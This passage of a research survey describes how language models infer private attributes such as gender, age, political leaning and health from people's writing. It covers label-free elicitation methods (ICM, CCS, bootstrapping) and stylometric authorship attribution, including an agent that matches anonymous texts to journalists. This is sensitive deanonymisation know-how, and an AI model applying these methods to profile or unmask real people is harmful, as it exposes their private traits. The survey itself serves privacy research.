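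Age was also difficult to infer on RedDust, a dataset that, according to *SPARC* (2026), labels more than 300,000 Reddit users from statements they made about themselves. In one comparison, off-the-shelf GPT-4o was right about gender 76% of the time and age 41% of the time. RoBERTa, a much smaller and older model that the researchers had fine-tuned for the task, was slightly less accurate on gender, at 72%, but much more accurate on age, at 66%.

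### Invented people for shared tests

Staab and colleagues did not release their Reddit dataset, because it contains sensitive guesses about real people. *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference* (2024) offers a substitute called SynthPAI, with 7,823 comments by 300 invented people. Language models played these people in Reddit-style threads, using profiles that listed age, job, home town and other attributes. Human reviewers then checked the labels for what each comment revealed. Human readers could not tell the comments from real ones, and experiments on them supported the same broad conclusions as experiments on real data.

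SynthPAI is harder than real Reddit data in some ways. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that its users write fewer and much shorter posts, and that its designers removed explicit clues. But it may also be easier, because a language model wrote each comment to fit a profile. A test on SynthPAI therefore partly measures whether one model can recognise text that another model generated to sound like, for example, a taxi driver. The dataset probably leaves out taxi drivers who write differently.

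### Politics, personality and health

More recent studies have looked at attributes that people may be more eager to hide. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, tested GPT-4o on 3,511 Debate.org members who called themselves Republicans or Democrats, and on about 2,000 Reddit users whose comments were popular in one of two partisan forums. They scored the guesses with F1, which combines precision and recall into a number between 0 and 1. Random guessing would score about 0.5 here.

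GPT-4o scored only 0.65 and 0.62 on individual texts from the two sites. It did much better when the researchers combined its guesses about several texts by the same person and kept only the most confident ones. On Reddit, this raised the score for writing outside political forums from 0.61 to 0.80. The model's least confident guesses were no better than chance, while its most confident ones scored above 0.8.

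How well the model inferred a person's party depended heavily on the subject. On Debate.org, arguments about religion (0.74) revealed party almost as well as arguments about politics (0.75). Science and health were somewhat less revealing, and sports, music and fashion less still. The model was also more confident about texts containing nonpolitical terms that have become politically charged, such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift". The Reddit result may not apply to people with milder views, because the researchers picked users whom fellow partisans had upvoted.

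*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026) compared how well personal attributes could be inferred from the ChatGPT, Google and YouTube histories of 212 people in India. The ChatGPT histories were the best source for education (an F1 of 0.78), age (0.54) and voting preference (0.52). Google searches were better for gender (0.90) and income (0.62), and YouTube searches for religion (0.83). The attributes have different numbers of possible answers, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that an attribute is easier to infer, but scores for the same attribute can be compared between sources. Long conversations give more of a person's background than search queries, which often state what someone wants in a few words.

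Personality is harder to infer. *Can LLMs Assess Personality?* (2026) cites work by Peters and Matz, who had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rate Facebook users on five standard traits. The ratings correlated at about 0.3 with the users' own questionnaire scores. Another study it cites found correlations of roughly 0.25 to 0.40. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation between people. That could help an advertiser targeting a million users, but it's a poor basis for judging an individual user.

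Health may be the most sensitive of these attributes, and inferences about it are hard to test because a test requires a diagnosis or at least the person's own account. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) lists several studies in which language models inferred depression, stress or suicidal thoughts from text. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), a study of health privacy, obtained the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria. However, the survey answers it used as ground truth covered only age, gender and country, so they can't confirm whether a user has an illness that a model infers.

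### Style or indirect statements

Staab and colleagues illustrate cues of style and content with invented examples modelled on real comments. One writer remembers watching the 1969 moon landing at the age of six, which reveals their current age. Another had to do "RS" in Switzerland before university, meaning the Swiss army's recruit school, which is compulsory only for men. A third complains about "kaypoh" people and ends a sentence with "leh", which suggests Singapore. The first two examples state facts indirectly, and only the third depends much on style.

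To see how much GPT-4 relied on explicit mentions, the researchers ran the Reddit comments through a commercial anonymiser, which blanked out the places, organisations, dates, ages and numbers it detected. GPT-4's accuracy on location dropped from about 86% to 55%. Its remaining correct guesses came from clues the anonymiser left in, such as regional slang and descriptions of local customs.

The anonymiser worked best on the easiest cases. Across the five attributes the researchers could test this way, accuracy fell from 85% to 44% on difficulty level 1, but only from 78% to 64% on level 3. On level 5 it fell from 69% to 62%, though that level seems to have had only 13 labels, so the drop would amount to one fewer correct guess. The experiment shows that models can infer attributes without explicit mentions of them. It can't show how much they rely on style and how much on indirect statements,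 because the anonymiser leaves both in place.

Style probably matters more for inferring sex than for inferring any other attribute. In the OkCupid experiment, dropping every profile with a word that gave away the author's gender only reduced accuracy from 90% to 88%. The remaining profiles still described hobbies and favourite films, which could be enough to reveal gender. A better check used student essays on set topics, which gave the writers much less choice of subject matter. GPT-3.5 still got their gender right about 80% of the time.

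A model can also infer a lot without a sample of someone's writing style. Staab and colleagues gave GPT-4 a few facts about people from US census records, such as their job, income and area, and asked it to fill in a missing one. For sex, income and place of birth, it did almost as well as classifiers trained on about 100,000 records. So when someone mentions their job and neighbourhood, a model can estimate their income from what it knows about both. Models probably infer location, occupation and politics mostly from content in this way.

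### How well people judge what they reveal

People are much worse at noticing indirect clues to personal information than explicit details such as a home address. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 American adults short comments from SynthPAI and asked which of eight attributes a language model could infer from each. Each comment had one target attribute, which participants recognised 48% of the time on average, compared with 40% for random answers. Only 8% of participants recognised the target in all four comments they saw, and 14% missed it in all four.

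Participants did best on location, which 67% recognised, and worst on occupation, which 21% recognised. In one comment about turning 30, the writer said that "folks respected me driving them around more". The attribute to infer was the writer's job as a taxi driver. People who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely did.

Participants also named many attributes that the dataset did not count as inferable. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the dataset. When the target was occupation, people often picked age instead, and the taxi driver's comment does mention an age. This doesn't affect the 48%, which depends only on the target attributes.

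The study may overstate how alert people normally are, because the participants knew it was about privacy and were looking for clues. They also read comments by invented strangers rather than their own. Someone who lives in Munich may find it easier to spot clues to their location in their own comments, because they know where they live, or harder, because local details seem ordinary to them.

### Stereotypes

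These guesses depend on patterns across groups, so they are most likely to be wrong about people who don't fit the patterns. A model can also learn associations that are common in its training data even if they are inaccurate. *DAIQ* (2025), which had models infer a person's demographics from a single question, found the same associations between professions and gender in several models.

*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) looked for such assumptions inside the models using linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property from a model's internal activations. In conversations where users never stated their ethnicity, a probe on Google's Gemma model classified the user as Asian 7.4% of the time. This rose to 98.8% when the conversations included topics stereotypically associated with Asian people. Yet when the researchers asked the models directly about the user's demographics, the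 answers hardly ever mentioned the stereotyped group. A model may therefore have inferred a user's demographics even if it doesn't state them when asked.

Brianne Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, tested models on writers who don't fit the stereotype. Three students had answered the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy wrote a formal, cautious paragraph about how happiness has many interpretations. A 28-year-old woman wrote about having a home, a car and a phone, and a 45-year-old man joked about ice hockey tickets. Lee asked six models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. In a separate condition, the models estimated the ages without being given options.

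| Model | Answers matched correctly | Average stated confidence | Boy's age estimated correctly, without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 0% |

The bottom three models did no better than chance, which would match a third of the answers correctly. They usually attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman, apparently because they associated formal, hedged writing with adults. Claude Fable 5 did very well when it was given the three people to choose from, but without those options its guess at the boy's age was usually off by more than three years. Much of its success at matching may have come from ruling out the other two people.

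Because Lee chose these answers for defying expectations and tested the same three texts more than a thousand times, the results don't measure how often models misjudge teenagers in general. They show that models can be confidently and consistently wrong about a particular person, so asking the same model again does little to catch the mistake.

Small changes to the prompt affected some models. Adding a sentence saying that writers adapt to their audience raised one model's accuracy by 21 points and brought another to a perfect score, but made no detectable difference to the three weakest models. Stating in the prompt that the answers came from a college biology final lowered the accuracy of the most accurate model.

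Lee also revealed the right answers and asked the models to explain their guesses. One model gave its own stereotyping as the reason in 68 of 114 explanations. That model also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it had to guess.

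## Eliciting the ability without labels

Someone who wants to sort anonymous posts by the sex of their authors usually has no correct answers to train a model on. Unsupervised elicitation is meant to get good answers from a model without them. It is mainly useful for base models, which may answer a plain question badly even when they have the knowledge to answer it well. If it works for facts about authors, a lack of labelled data doesn't protect anyone. But it adds little if a plain question already works nearly as well.

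The best-known method is Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which Wen and colleagues introduced in 2025 to train models on tasks that people can't grade reliably, not to study privacy. They chose guessing an author's gender as an example of a task that models do far better than people.

### How Internal Coherence Maximization works

ICM takes a set of unlabelled examples and searches for the labels that fit together best according to a base model. One part of the fit is mutual predictability. Hide one label, show the model all the other examples with their labels, and record the probability it gives to the hidden one. Then do the same for every label and add up the logarithms:

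$$P(D)=\sum_{i}\log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D\setminus\{(x_i,y_i)\}\big)$$

Here *D* is the labelled set, $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its current label and $p_\theta$ is the model's probability. The sum is high when the labels seem to follow a rule that the model can infer from the other examples.

Unfortunately, "call everything true" is also a rule, and a very predictable one. ICM therefore counts the logical contradictions among the labels, $I(D)$, and subtracts them:

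$$U(D)=\alpha P(D)-I(D)$$

The constant α sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues started with α = 50 and sometimes lowered it when the search was too slow.

Four invented posts show how the score behaves:

> 1. My wife says the shed is not a second home. We'll see.
> 2. Cried all through the school play, so proud of my little girl!!
> 3. Finally beat the last boss at 2 am. Work will be grim.
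> 4. Long lunch with the girls, sooo needed it.

Suppose a man wrote one of posts 1 and 2 and a woman wrote the other, and likewise for posts 3 and 4. Each pair produces two claims, such as "a man is more likely to have written post 1 than post 2" and its reverse. ICM has to label all four claims true or false, and a claim and its reverse can't both be true. The probabilities in this table are invented too.

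| Labels | Probability of each label given the others | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men wrote 1 and 3 | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −21.1 |
| Men wrote 2 and 4 | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −102.2 |
| Men wrote 1 and 4 | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −240.8 |
| Every claim is true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −14.3 |

Among the labellings without contradictions, attributing posts 1 and 3 to men scores highest by far, because it matches a concept the model already has. But calling every claim true scores even higher. Its two contradictions count as four, since the formula counts each pair in both orders, but a penalty of four is tiny next to an α of 50. Wen and colleagues also found in practice that maximising the score left many contradictions, so they added a step that repairs them directly.

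Nothing in the table depends on who really wrote the posts. If post 3 is by a woman who likes video games, ICM will probably label it wrongly and give the wrong label a good score.

With four claims there are only 16 possible labellings to check. With thousands of claims nobody could check them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
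2. Pick another example, or one that already has a label, and give it the label that the model finds most probable given the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, try the consistent combinations for that pair and keep the one with the best score.
4. If the overall score went up, keep the change. If it went down by Δ, keep the change anyway with probability $e^{-\Delta/T}$, then return to step 2.

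The "temperature" *T* starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search keeps a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. Accepting some bad changes early helps the search escape a poor start. In a test on common misconceptions, the final accuracy dropped only moderately even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong.

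*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation for why labels chosen only for coherence can be accurate. It treats coherence as a preference for simple answers. A set of labels is coherent if it takes few bits to describe to someone who already knows what the pretrained model knows. This favours the truth when the truth is a pattern the model learned well, and otherwise it favours some other pattern.

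### The author-gender test

For the gender test, Wen and colleagues paired posts by men with posts by women from the Blog Authorship Corpus and asked which post in each pair was the man's. The base model was Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama, using golden labels | 80.5% |
| Llama, using labels from ICM | 79.7% |
| Llama, using labels from GPT-4o | 77.0% |
| Five human annotators | 60% |

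The researchers also found the match with golden labels suspiciously good, on this and other tasks. They deleted the answers from a copy of the data and reran the method, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on a different model.

The human figure is less precise than the others because the annotators judged only 100 test examples, so it could easily be off by up to ten points in either direction. The team hired them through the freelancing site Upwork, and all were native speakers with a lot of experience in reading and writing. On another 48 examples, which the team wanted to use as prompts for Llama, the annotators got 53.8% right. Still, 80% is well above what these readers could do.

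The blogs may also have been in Llama's training data, because they had been on the public web since 2004. Wen and colleagues couldn't inspect that data. They weren't worried about this, partly because the base models did little better than chance on their three main benchmarks when asked a plain question. But that reason doesn't apply to gender, where a plain question worked much better. If the training data included bloggers' profiles next to their posts, some of Llama's 80% would come from memory.

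### How much a plain question already achieves

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*, tried to find out which parts of ICM do the work. They repeated the gender test with the same model and got a very different picture of how much there was to elicit:

| | Wen and colleagues | Shrivastava and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question, no examples | about 65% | about 75% |
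| Many examples with golden labels | about 80% | about 78% |
| Difference | about 15 points | about 3 points |

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a space at the end of the original prompts may explain part of the ten-point difference, though they aren't sure. Llama usually treats a space as the start of the next word, so a prompt that already ends in one is unusual input, and the model often continues it with a number. Removing the space improved results slightly for plain questions and rather more for prompts with random labels.

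They then tried simpler substitutes for ICM. The crudest is to put examples in the prompt and label them at random, which still shows the model what kind of text to expect and how to answer. On a task about which of two chatbot replies was better, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within a point of its accuracy with golden labels. On author gender, the model did significantly worse with random labels than with a plain question. Presumably "which post did a man write?" was already clear enough, so wrong examples could only lower accuracy.

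Bootstrapping worked much better. The model answers a plain question about some examples, and its answers become the labels in the next prompt. One round was enough to match golden labels on the gender task. The procedure uses no coherence score or annealing, and it can use the model's first answers as they are.

ICM itself did badly when Shrivastava and colleagues ran it with the original code. On the gender task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 65% and then fell to about 60%, lower than the accuracy from asking the model a plain question. They had confirmed the settings with the original team, and other researchers reported similar problems to them. Stopping at the peak would have helped a little, but no one can identify the peak without the correct answers.

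ICM has worked on other tasks. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) got strong results with it on moral judgements, using four base models. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (Mahbub, Pei and Feng, 2026) also got strong results, on survey questions, although one of its authors had worked on the original method. Mahbub and colleagues ran the search several times from different random starts and kept the highest-scoring result, which may protect against a bad run. For author gender, Shrivastava and colleagues couldn't reproduce the original result, even though their team also included one of the original authors.

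The methods also differ greatly in how much computation they need. Every time ICM considers a label, it recomputes the predictability of all the labels it has assigned so far. For 256 examples this takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, and doubling the number of examples quadruples the work. Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200s, high-end Nvidia chips, to label 256 examples with the 70B model. The work for bootstrapping grows only in proportion to the number of examples it labels. It labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in a few minutes with up to 32. Wen and colleagues describe a faster version of ICM that fine-tunes the model on batches of labels, but they designed it for training chatbots and report no gender results for it.

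Once the prompt was sound, asking a plain question worked nearly as well as using golden labels or bootstrapping, at least for this attribute. On the newer figures, a plain question got the model to 75%, and neither of the other methods added more than about three points. GPT-4o's labels, which also came from plain questions, produced a similar 77%.

Those golden-label scores are a ceiling only for prompting with examples, and a model trained on far more examples might do better. On two other tasks, Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training data from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000. Fine-tuning on golden labels gained roughly ten points, while the label-free methods mostly gained nothing or collapsed. The researchers suspect that training runs of this size teach the model something new. Nobody has reported the same comparison for author gender.

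### What 80% on pairs means for a single post

The gender test is also easier than the task an attacker would face. To build each pair, the researchers had to know that one author was a man and the other a woman. Two posts picked at random could be by two men, two women, or one of each in either order. If men and women are equally common, these four possibilities are equally likely, and identifying the right one takes two bits of information. Knowing that the pair is mixed provides one of those bits. An attacker with only unlabelled posts can't build such pairs without already knowing each author's gender.

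We can estimate what the result would mean for single posts by assuming that the model scores each post on how much it seems to be by a man, and picks the higher-scoring post in each pair. The share of mixed pairs it gets right then equals the AUC, so 80% accuracy on these pairs is an AUC of 0.80.

Converting this into accuracy on single posts takes an assumption about how the scores are spread. Let the scores of men's and women's posts follow two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1 and means that are *d′* apart. The difference between a man's score and a woman's then has a mean of *d′* and a standard deviation of √2. With a single post there is nothing to compare, so the best the model can do is use a cut-off halfway between the two means, at a distance of *d′*/2 from each. This gives

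$$\text{accuracy on pairs}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right),\qquad \text{accuracy on single posts}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right)$$

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. For 80% on pairs, $d'=\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.80)\approx 1.19$, and Φ(0.595) is about 72%. The same conversion for the other results gives:

| | Pairs | Single posts (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
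| Human annotators | 60% | 57% |
| Plain question, newer test | 75% | 68% |
| Golden labels, newer test | 78% | 71% |
| ICM, original test | 80% | 72% |

These estimates may be a little high. The model could compare the two posts, which it can't do when given only one. They also assume that men and women are equally common and that someone has found the right cut-off. On a forum where 90% of members are men, always guessing "man" would beat all of these methods.

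A single blog post often contains no useful clue about its author, and elicitation can't help when the clue is missing. Most accounts have more than one post, though. In the test by Staab and colleagues, GPT-4 identified the gender of Twitter users 90% of the time, using 100 tweets from each user.

### Why the concept has to be salient

ICM can only find a concept that the model would think of from the task description and examples. To show this, Wen and colleagues invented a reader who loves poems about the sun. They generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", counted that one as better, and asked Llama which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

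The model can tell whether a poem contains the word "sun", but the rule that such poems are "better" was not salient, in the terms of this field. ICM uses no labels, so nothing indicated the rule, and other ideas of what makes a poem good fit the question much more naturally. A few labelled pairs might have revealed it.

For author gender, the model can identify the intended concept mostly from the wording of the question. "Which post did a man write?" names the concept, and the model's training data includes a great deal about how men and women write. In the comments on the announcement by Wen and colleagues, a person replicating the method suspected that naming a concept such as "truthfulness" mattered a lot, along with the consistency rule. That person also ran the method on everyday moral dilemmas and asked for an explanation of the resulting labels. The model had split the answers into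 restraint and self-care on one side and assertiveness and duty on the other. This is a reasonable division, but there are many others, and the method doesn't specify which one a user wants.

Salience also seems to come in degrees. Alizadeh and colleagues found that ICM raised the same small Mistral model's accuracy from 67% to 96% on everyday moral judgements, but only from 49% to 60% on questions about which of two situations was more pleasant. We should expect facts about authors to vary in salience too.

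Labels that match the model's own idea of a concept can be more useful than their accuracy suggests. When Mahbub and colleagues made ICM's labels less coherent but kept them equally accurate, prompts with the altered labels did about eight points worse on two sets of survey questions. Wen and colleagues had found a similar effect on their benchmarks. A model can work out the rule from coherent examples and apply it to new cases, but scattered mistakes make the rule harder to find. But coherent mistakes are hard to notice. If a model's idea of "written by a man" is partly a stereotype, ICM will apply the stereotype consistently.

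### Methods that find whatever stands out

An older method makes the problem of salience easier to see. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which ignores what a model says and looks at its internal activations, the numbers it computes while reading. Take a blog post and add the question "Did a man write this?", once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". CCS trains a linear probe that turns the activations for each version into a probability that the answer is true. Call these $p^+$ and $p^-$. The probe has to minimise

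$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\big[p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big]^2+\min\{p_i^+,p_i^-\}^2\Big)$$

The squared bracket is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for opposite answers. A probe could satisfy that by always giving 0.5, so the other term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero. Before training the probe, CCS subtracts the average "yes" activation from the activation of each "yes" version, and does the same for "no". Otherwise the probe might detect only which word came last.

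Averaged over ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for plain questions with a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%. Wen and colleagues later compared CCS with ICM on three tasks and found that CCS scored 10 to 28 points lower, even though they used the model's best layer for CCS on each task. The three tasks didn't include author gender.

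CCS also doesn't identify which answer is which. Swapping "yes" and "no" leaves the loss unchanged, so the probe might separate posts perfectly by sex without showing which group is the men's. Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the better score, which requires labels. Scoville, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way*, argue that this makes the method semi-supervised. They propose first training the probe briefly on descriptions of the two answers, such as "color is blue" and "color isn't blue", so that it starts with the answers the right way round. For author gender the problem is minor, since anyone could read a few posts from each group and make a good guess.

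*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) raises a more serious objection by proving that the CCS loss is not specific to knowledge. A probe can reach zero loss by detecting any yes-or-no property of a post, such as whether it mentions food. If the probe sets $p^+$ to 1 and $p^-$ to 0 for posts that mention food, and reverses them for posts that don't, the probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always zero. By this measure, a probe for food is as good as a probe for the author's sex.

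The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews. The accuracy of CCS and two other unsupervised methods at separating positive reviews from negative ones fell to chance, and many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of someone called Alice, and the methods recovered her opinion instead of the reviewer's.

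In real blog posts, the most prominent feature might be age. Themes typical of men's blogs become more common as bloggers get older, so a method that finds the most prominent split could separate teenagers from adults rather than men from women. On a balanced sample, its accuracy on sex might be poor, or just good enough to be misleading. Farquhar and colleagues also found that CCS gave much the same answers as a standard statistical method that finds the direction in which activations vary most, which suggests that CCS also mostly finds whatever feature is most prominent.

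Wen and colleagues offer mutual predictability as their answer to this objection. ICM also takes its question in words, which can help steer it towards the right concept. But the sun poems show that steering has limits, and labels for whether a text mentions food would be very predictable from one another. Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to avoid silly distractions like the banana but still have trouble with subtler ones.

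### Misleading and unbalanced data

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested that prediction in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a follow-up to their gender re-examination. They argue that the usual benchmarks are too easy because they tend to have equal numbers of each answer, a clear answer to every question, and no feature more salient than the truth. They built datasets without these advantages and tried bootstrapping, CCS and several other methods on them. They left out ICM because bootstrapping had given similar accuracy with much less compute.

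One experiment tested distractions using pairs of solutions to school maths problems. The more a distracting feature stood out, the more points the methods lost. Most lost more than ten points when the prompt said that a professor agreed with one of the two answers, chosen at random. Most lost less than five points with extra punctuation, and less than two with a change of tense.

Other experiments used distractions that were already in the data. One set of political statements had labels for whether each was true and whether it was left-wing, and the two were unrelated. Every method could sort the statements by political leaning when that was the goal, but nearly all of them still did so when the goal was to sort by truth. Most methods that were supposed to find sexually explicit comments identified toxic comments at least as well as explicit ones. Bootstrapping was the exception, but it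 still sorted the political statements by leaning when the goal was truth.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately to reduce the influence of obvious but irrelevant differences. Canavan and colleagues found that this made no appreciable difference to results on the maths problems that included the professor's opinion.

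Unbalanced data had less predictable effects. When the maths examples were all incorrect, CCS worked about as well as it did on a balanced set, or better, but it did significantly worse when they were all correct. In a test on spotting malicious computer commands, none of the label-free methods scored an AUC above 0.75 when at least 99% of the training examples were harmless. Imbalance also matters for inferring an author's gender, because many forums have far more men than women, or the reverse. The blog pairs avoid the problem because every true claim is paired with a matching false one.

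For the last challenge, the team mixed maths problems with political opinions, which have no right answer. The methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the maths. A method with the same fault would confidently guess an author's age from a post that contains no clue to it. Someone who kept only the most confident guesses, hoping to raise precision, would then keep many worthless ones. Confidence can be a good guide to accuracy, as GPT-4o's was when Lee, Kim and colleagues had it guess people's political party. But a user without labels has no way to tell whether it is in their case.

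### Which attributes are likely to be salient

None of the follow-up's datasets involves guessing a fact about an author. Sex appears to be the only author attribute for which a published study has tested eliciting the ability from a base model without labels. For other attributes, the best available evidence is indirect.

| Attribute | Label-free test on base models? | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
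| Sex | Yes, on mixed pairs of blog posts | About 75% from a plain question |
| Political leaning | None found | Methods picked out the leaning of statements even when asked about truth |
| Age | None found | On Reddit users, a plain question to GPT-4o did much worse than a small trained model |
| Location | None found | GPT-4 often names the right place when asked |
| Education and income | None found | GPT-4's two weakest attributes on Reddit comments |
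| Sexuality and health | None found | GPT-3.5 wrongly labelled many straight people as gay or bisexual |

Political leaning is the strongest candidate after sex. The result with the political statements shows that it is very prominent to Llama, although a politician's statement about taxes reveals much more than an ordinary person's post about a ferry. Mahbub and colleagues provide related evidence by running ICM in the opposite direction. They gave the model a group, such as Republicans or people in Turkey, and had it infer the group's answers to survey questions. On average, prompts with the resulting labels predicted further answers as well as prompts with real survey answers did. But for political independents, and for people in Nigeria and Russia, they did not do significantly better than a plain question. A model with little information about what independents think will probably also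 have trouble recognising one.

It is harder to predict whether models can infer age without labels. Models certainly associate homework with teenagers, so asking "teenager or adult?" might work well. Whether a writer is over 30 is a less natural question because style doesn't change abruptly at that age, so a few labelled examples could help by showing the model where the cutoff is. This could explain the weak GPT-4o result on Reddit, but the model may instead have learned little about how age affects writing.

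ICM chooses from a short list of labels, so it could infer whether a writer lives in Britain or America but is poorly suited to identifying their town. Asking a current chatbot directly already works for both. The risk of confident mistakes is greatest for health and sexuality, because the groups of interest are usually small and the stereotypes about them are strong. The follow-up found label-free methods least reliable in such unbalanced and misleading conditions.

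## Eliciting the ability with a few labelled examples

A user who has some labelled examples can use them to show the model which concept is intended. Such examples are often easy to get. In authorship attribution, every signed article is one. Labels for private attributes take more effort to collect, but many people state their age or sex online, as the Reddit users in the RedDust dataset did.

A user can put the labelled examples in the prompt, use them to train a linear probe, or fine-tune the model on them. These routes need different things:

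| Route | Access | Labels in the main tests | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Any chatbot | One to 500 signed texts per candidate author | One or more queries per text, with no training |
| Linear probe | The model's internal activations, so usually a downloadable model | 2,400 to 4,500 conversations per attribute | One run of the model per text, then a quick regression |
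| Light fine-tuning | A downloadable model or a company's fine-tuning service | One to several hundred demonstrations, but of other skills | A short training run |

### Matching texts by the same author

The simplest prompt contains one text by the target and asks which other texts the same person wrote. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) tested this on emails, blogs, film reviews, newspaper articles and 24,095 machine-learning papers by 1,500 authors. The models are now well out of date, so the results show only what was possible in 2024.

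The *Guardian* articles were the hardest test. Matching pairs were by one author on different topics, and non-matching pairs were by different authors on the same topic, so a model that relied on topic would get both kinds wrong. When half the pairs matched, GPT-4-turbo found 51% of the matches with a precision of 74%. When only a quarter matched, it found a similar share (55%), but its precision fell to 46%.

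These figures imply that GPT-4-turbo wrongly matched about one in five pairs by different authors. At that error rate, precision depends mostly on how rare true matches are. If one pair in a hundred were by the same author, only about 3% of the matches it reported would be right.

In another test, the model had to pick papers by the target author from a pool. With five authors and 50 papers, GPT-4-turbo's first choice was right 70% of the time, compared with 18% for a random choice. With a prompt to ignore the topic and look at style, its accuracy fell to 53%. Topic probably helped, because researchers tend to write several papers on the same subject. But each setting had only ten target papers, so the drop could be due to chance.

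Many of these papers had several authors, and the one the model had to identify may have written little of the text. Wen, Guo and Zhang therefore repeated the test using only papers on which that person was first author. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first choice was then right 90% of the time with five candidates. Some other results from this version look wrong, though. GPT-4-turbo scored exactly two-thirds with both five and ten candidates and with both prompts, and its score didn't vary at all between the ten groups of candidates, which seems very unlikely to happen by chance.

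### One signed sample per candidate

Ordinary attribution gives the model known writing by each candidate. Habib, Adewumi and colleagues (2026), in *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution*, tested how much one sample per candidate helps, using ten bloggers and three small open models. When the prompt listed the candidates only as anonymous labels, the best accuracy was 12%, about the same as guessing. With one sample by each blogger, the best model reached 43%. With a short, model-written description of each sample's style in place of the sample, the best result was 33%.

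Comparing style embeddings scored 57%, higher than any of the prompts, and needed no chatbot. The embeddings scored only 37% at first. The researchers raised this to 57% by trying different settings on the same 30 texts they used for scoring, so the gain may not carry over to new texts. With only 30 texts, a score of 43% is 13 correct guesses.

Larger models have identified authors much more accurately from a single sample. Huang and colleagues had earlier reported an F1 score of 84% for GPT-4 with one sample per author, compared with 31% for GPT-3.5. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), a review, describes another method that reached about 85% with Llama 3 70B on blogs and film reviews, again with ten authors and one sample from each. It uses the probabilities the model calculates, not a written answer, so it won't work with a chatbot that doesn't provide access to them.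 When there are few candidate authors, the choice of model seems to matter more than the amount of labelled text.

### A database of known writing

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used far more signed text. They built an agent on GPT-4.1 and tested it on two collections of journalism, one with over 2.5 million articles and more than 13,000 named authors. The agent measures eleven simple properties of each text, such as average sentence length, the number of punctuation marks and the share of words that appear only once. It adds a short description of the style, and the model judges from this profile whether two texts have the same author. A database stores each journalist's average profile, so the agent doesn't have to search the web for samples every time.

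In the targeted test, the agent had to find articles by one or more chosen journalists in a set where half the articles were by other people. The table gives F1 scores for the agent and for the same model comparing texts without the measurements.

| Known articles per author | One target, no measurements | One target, with measurements | Three targets, no measurements | Three targets, with measurements |
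|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.243 | 0.312 |
| 200 | 0.699 | 0.801 | 0.223 | 0.551 |
| 500 | 0.681 | 0.827 | 0.198 | 0.595 |

The agent improved a lot with more articles, up to about 300 per author. Without the measurements, extra articles hardly helped with one target and made the results slightly worse with three. Averages over hundreds of articles are steadier than averages over ten, and a program can calculate them exactly. By contrast, the model working alone tended to decide that any two articles differed in style.

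The score for ten articles may mean very little, because half of the articles are matches and calling every one a match would give an F1 of 0.67 under the usual definition. Zhang and Zhang don't say how they averaged their scores, so it isn't clear whether this is the right baseline. Accuracy also fell quickly as they added targets, and the F1 score with ten journalists was 0.363.

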